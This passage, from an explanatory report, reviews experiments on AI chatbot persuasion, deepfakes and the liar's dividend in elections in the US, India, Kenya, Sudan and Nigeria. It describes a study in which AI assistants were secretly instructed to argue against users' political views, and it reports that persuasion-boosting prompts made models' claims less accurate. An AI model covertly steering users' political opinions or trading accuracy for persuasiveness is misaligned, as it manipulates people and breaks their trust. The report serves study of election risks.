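|---|---|---|---|
| 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 | No persuasive conversation | About 7 points | Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) |
| Chat with GPT-4.5 | No persuasive conversation | 10.5 points | Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) |
| Chat with an ordinary person | Chat with AI on a non-political topic | 4.7 points | Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) |
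| Chat with an elite debater | Chat with AI on a non-political topic | 8.3 points | Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) |
| Chat with a persuasive AI model | Chat with AI on a non-political topic | About 13 points | Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) |

The chatbots seem to persuade mainly by supplying information. In the 2025 study, telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. With that instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a campaign could spread falsehoods through a chatbot without asking it to lie. Most claims in Lin and colleagues' trials were accurate, so their results are evidence about persuasion in general more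 than about disinformation.

A campaign would not need an expensive model. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) trained a model to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies. Using it to pick a small downloadable model's replies raised their effect from about 6 points to 9, making them at least as persuasive as those of a much larger OpenAI model.

AI's advantage over people depended on how much it could write. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limited AI still moved opinions by nearly 10 points. But comments of up to ten words, like a marketing company's in the Philippines, are too short to include much evidence.

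Chatbots can also influence what people do. In the same study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour, including signing petitions. But signing a petition straight after a chat takes much less effort than voting weeks later.

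It is less clear that a chatbot persuades better than an ordinary advert. Science in Poland reports that the American effects were roughly four times those of traditional advertising, but the adverts in that comparison came from the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) tested a chatbot using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds in the same experiment, with 5,267 people and three policy issues. The chatbot was no more persuasive than the video. Newer models may do better, and views on policies may respond differently from views on candidates.

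### Why a conversation differs from a forwarded video

David Rand, a senior author of both December 2025 papers, told Scientific American that the findings contradict the usual view that changing people's minds about politics is extremely hard. But the researchers chose the topics and recruited people to discuss them. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

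Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conversations where people mostly chose their own topics. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use an AI assistant they had built. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' assistants to argue against the participant's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. These assistants raised the subject only when it fit naturally into a conversation.

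After eight weeks, these participants' attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations compared with those of people using an unmodified assistant. Some members of the comparison group then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. That conversation moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations compared with those of people who chatted about autumn. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point after the hidden persuasion, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and by 21 points after the single open conversation.

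After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The share reached 60 per cent by the end, after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Lack of exposure explains only part of the weak result, because even if all of the change occurred among that 60 per cent, the effect on them would have been only about 0.06 standard deviations.

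How much attention people pay to the topic seems to matter more than whether the persuasion is open. In an earlier test, Velez and colleagues gave participants an incentive to discuss social media with the assistant. It favoured social media with some participants and was balanced with others. The favourable version moved views by 0.17 standard deviations, and some of the effect remained three weeks later.

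A forwarded video usually gets less attention than any of these directed conversations. It arrives among family news and football clips, and many people will stop watching after a few seconds. The British participants in the 2025 study chatted with a model for nine minutes on average, and it could answer their objections, which a video can't do. The 200-word messages in that study shifted opinions without any conversation, but participants had agreed to read them. A video's main advantage is that it can reach people who would never choose to discuss politics with a chatbot.

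The chatbot results would apply more directly if campaigns used AI to talk to voters individually on WhatsApp. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) note that campaigns in India and Brazil rely heavily on messaging apps, and Indian parties have already made automated calls with cloned voices. Nobody seems to have tested whether voters there would keep replying long enough to be persuaded.

### Would the results hold in India, Kenya or Nigeria?

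Only three published experiments seem to have tested AI-made political content in low- and middle-income countries: the trials in Kenya and South Africa, and a study of how a deepfake affected trust in news in India. There seem to be none from Nigeria, Brazil or Indonesia, and no trial of a persuasive political chatbot in any low- or middle-income country. A plan called *Russian Disinformation in Kenya* describes an experiment with about 5,000 young urban Kenyans, but it concerns written posts and has no results yet.

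Findings from one country may not hold in another. Badrinathan (2020) gave people in India an hour of training on how to check information, using examples of false political stories. Two weeks later, they were not significantly better at identifying misinformation, although American studies had found that much lighter measures could help.

Political messages on WhatsApp can change opinions in India even without AI. Carney (2023), in *The Effect of Social Media on Voters*, randomly invited people in Tamil Nadu to join WhatsApp groups that parties ran. Joining shifted their opinions towards the party that ran the group, but it also made them better at telling true news from false. A party with a large network could therefore persuade people with AI content, though Carney's result gives no reason to think AI would work better than the messages parties already send.

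Newer internet users might be easier to deceive with a fake video, particularly if a relative forwards it. ICTworks describes interviews with 36 social media users in rural and urban India. Many thought that fake videos would have obvious flaws, or that they would never come across one because they dealt only with friends and family online. The interviews suggest that some people are unprepared for convincing fakes, but they don't show that seeing one changes those people's political views.

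Some experimental evidence suggests that party ties affect what voters believe. Kenyans were more willing to believe a deepfake about a candidate they opposed, so voters without a strong preference may have less reason to reject one. Chatbots had larger effects in Canada and Poland than in the United States, which might also reflect weaker attachment to candidates, but the countries differ in many other ways. *Preaching to the converted*, a study of campaign misinformation in India, argues that false claims can win over other parties' supporters if they appeal to a social identity that crosses party lines. If so, weak party ties alone would not predict whom a fake persuades.

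Widespread distrust of online content could make AI less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT changed fewer minds when people thought it was politically biased. There is also a little evidence from Sudan, which has been at war since April 2023. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) studied reactions on X to an AI-generated recording in which the head of the army seemed to order an attack on civilians. Of 106 popular comments, 82 per cent expressed distrust and 9 per cent trust.

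Few of the Sudanese commenters seem to have recognised that the recording was made with AI. Suspected use of AI made up only about a tenth of the reasons they gave for doubting it, while the most common reason was distrust of the Israeli news presenter who had posted it. Some commenters accepted the recording as real and defended what the general seemed to say. Popular comments are also a poor guide to what other users thought, so this is weak evidence that distrust protects people from deepfakes.

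Ethnic voting could leave campaigns with fewer people to persuade. In the South African control group, warmth towards independence averaged 65 out of 100 among white participants and 31 among Black participants, a much larger gap than any effect of the avatars. Patronage could have a similar effect, because a family that expects a candidate to pave its road may not care about a video attacking his character. Both arguments are plausible, but none of these trials tested whether people who vote based on ethnicity or patronage are harder to persuade with AI.

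Offline campaigning should also limit AI's effect, since people who get their politics from rallies and radio see fewer online videos. There is no experimental evidence on this, and AI-generated content can still reach people offline. Mohamed reports that Sudan's national television shared a recording of the country's main paramilitary leader that a member of the public had made with AI, so people who never went online could have heard it.

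### When a politician calls a real recording fake

The liar's dividend is the advantage a politician gains by dismissing genuine evidence as an AI fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested a broader tactic, falsely calling a story about a real scandal misinformation or a deepfake, in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. When participants read about the scandal, this response won the politician more support than silence or an apology. It mostly failed when they saw the scandal on video.

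AI may be responsible for only part of this advantage. Calling a story misinformation was at least as effective as simply denying it, but that doesn't show that AI gave politicians a much better excuse. The tactic is also older than ChatGPT. In 2017 an American mayor called recordings of his offensive remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were genuine. In Gabon, a video showed the president looking healthy, and an allegation that it was a deepfake helped spur a failed coup in January 2019.

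Schiff and colleagues tested text and video but not audio, which politicians in India and Nigeria have often disputed. Video may also be less convincing now than during their experiments, because many more people have since seen realistic AI videos.

The best-known Indian dispute began in April 2023 with a leaked recording in which Palanivel Thiagarajan, then finance minister of Tamil Nadu, seemed to accuse members of his own party of illegally amassing about $3.6 billion. In a second recording, he seemed to criticise the party and praise the rival BJP. Thiagarajan said both recordings were fabricated. Specialists who examined them for Rest of World judged the second authentic but could not determine whether the first was. The chief minister moved him to the information technology ministry in May, so the denial did not save his post, though he might have lost more without it.

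The more recent Nigerian case is harder to assess. In November 2026, Akintunde Babatunde, who runs the Centre for Journalism, Innovation and Development in Abuja, told Deutsche Welle that a lawmaker had made inflammatory remarks at a campaign rally and then claimed that clips of them were manipulated. The article, which allAfrica carried, does not name the lawmaker or describe any test of the clips. A rally speech should be easier to verify than the alleged phone call involving Peter Obi, because many people would have heard the speech and several may have filmed it. It is not known whether voters believed the lawmaker.

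People do not always believe a politician who dismisses a real recording as fake. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording of him with two other men was AI-generated, but investigations found it authentic. Mohamed examined 105 popular comments on Ardol's statement and found that 91 per cent expressed distrust of it, while about 2 per cent expressed belief. Ardol's poor reputation partly explains the distrust. Many commenters also argued that AI could not imitate several people talking over one another with local slang and inside jokes. That argument was reasonable in 2023 but is much less convincing now.

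Actual deepfakes can also make people doubt true information. *Adjusting news accuracy perceptions after deepfakes exposure*, a survey experiment in India by Ahmed, Wang and Bee, found that people who watched a malicious deepfake then rated news about the person in it as less accurate. Warnings can cause doubt too. In online experiments, information about deepfakes made people disbelieve real videos as well as fake ones and did not help them tell the two apart. However, the false denials that Schiff and colleagues tested generally did not reduce trust in the media, so a politician may benefit from one without making voters more sceptical in general.

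### Why counts of AI content miss this doubt

When a politician falsely calls a genuine recording AI-generated, there is no AI item to count. A fact-checker might report that the recording is real, which would slightly lower AI's share of the archive. If the fact-checker wrongly accepts the denial, AI's share would rise even though nobody used AI.

Doubt can also spread without any increase in AI content. A single famous deepfake, or a news story about one, could make many later denials sound more plausible. AI's share of BOOM's fact-checks more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, but that doesn't show whether Indians became more likely to dismiss real recordings.

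Measuring this effect requires genuine evidence, such as a real recording of a politician. Researchers could play the recording to Nigerian voters, then randomly assign them to hear that the politician calls it AI-generated, that he denies it without mentioning AI, or nothing more. If he had more support after the AI claim than after the other denial, the difference would be the part of the liar's dividend that comes from AI. Repeating the experiment with new voters at the next election would show whether that part was growing.
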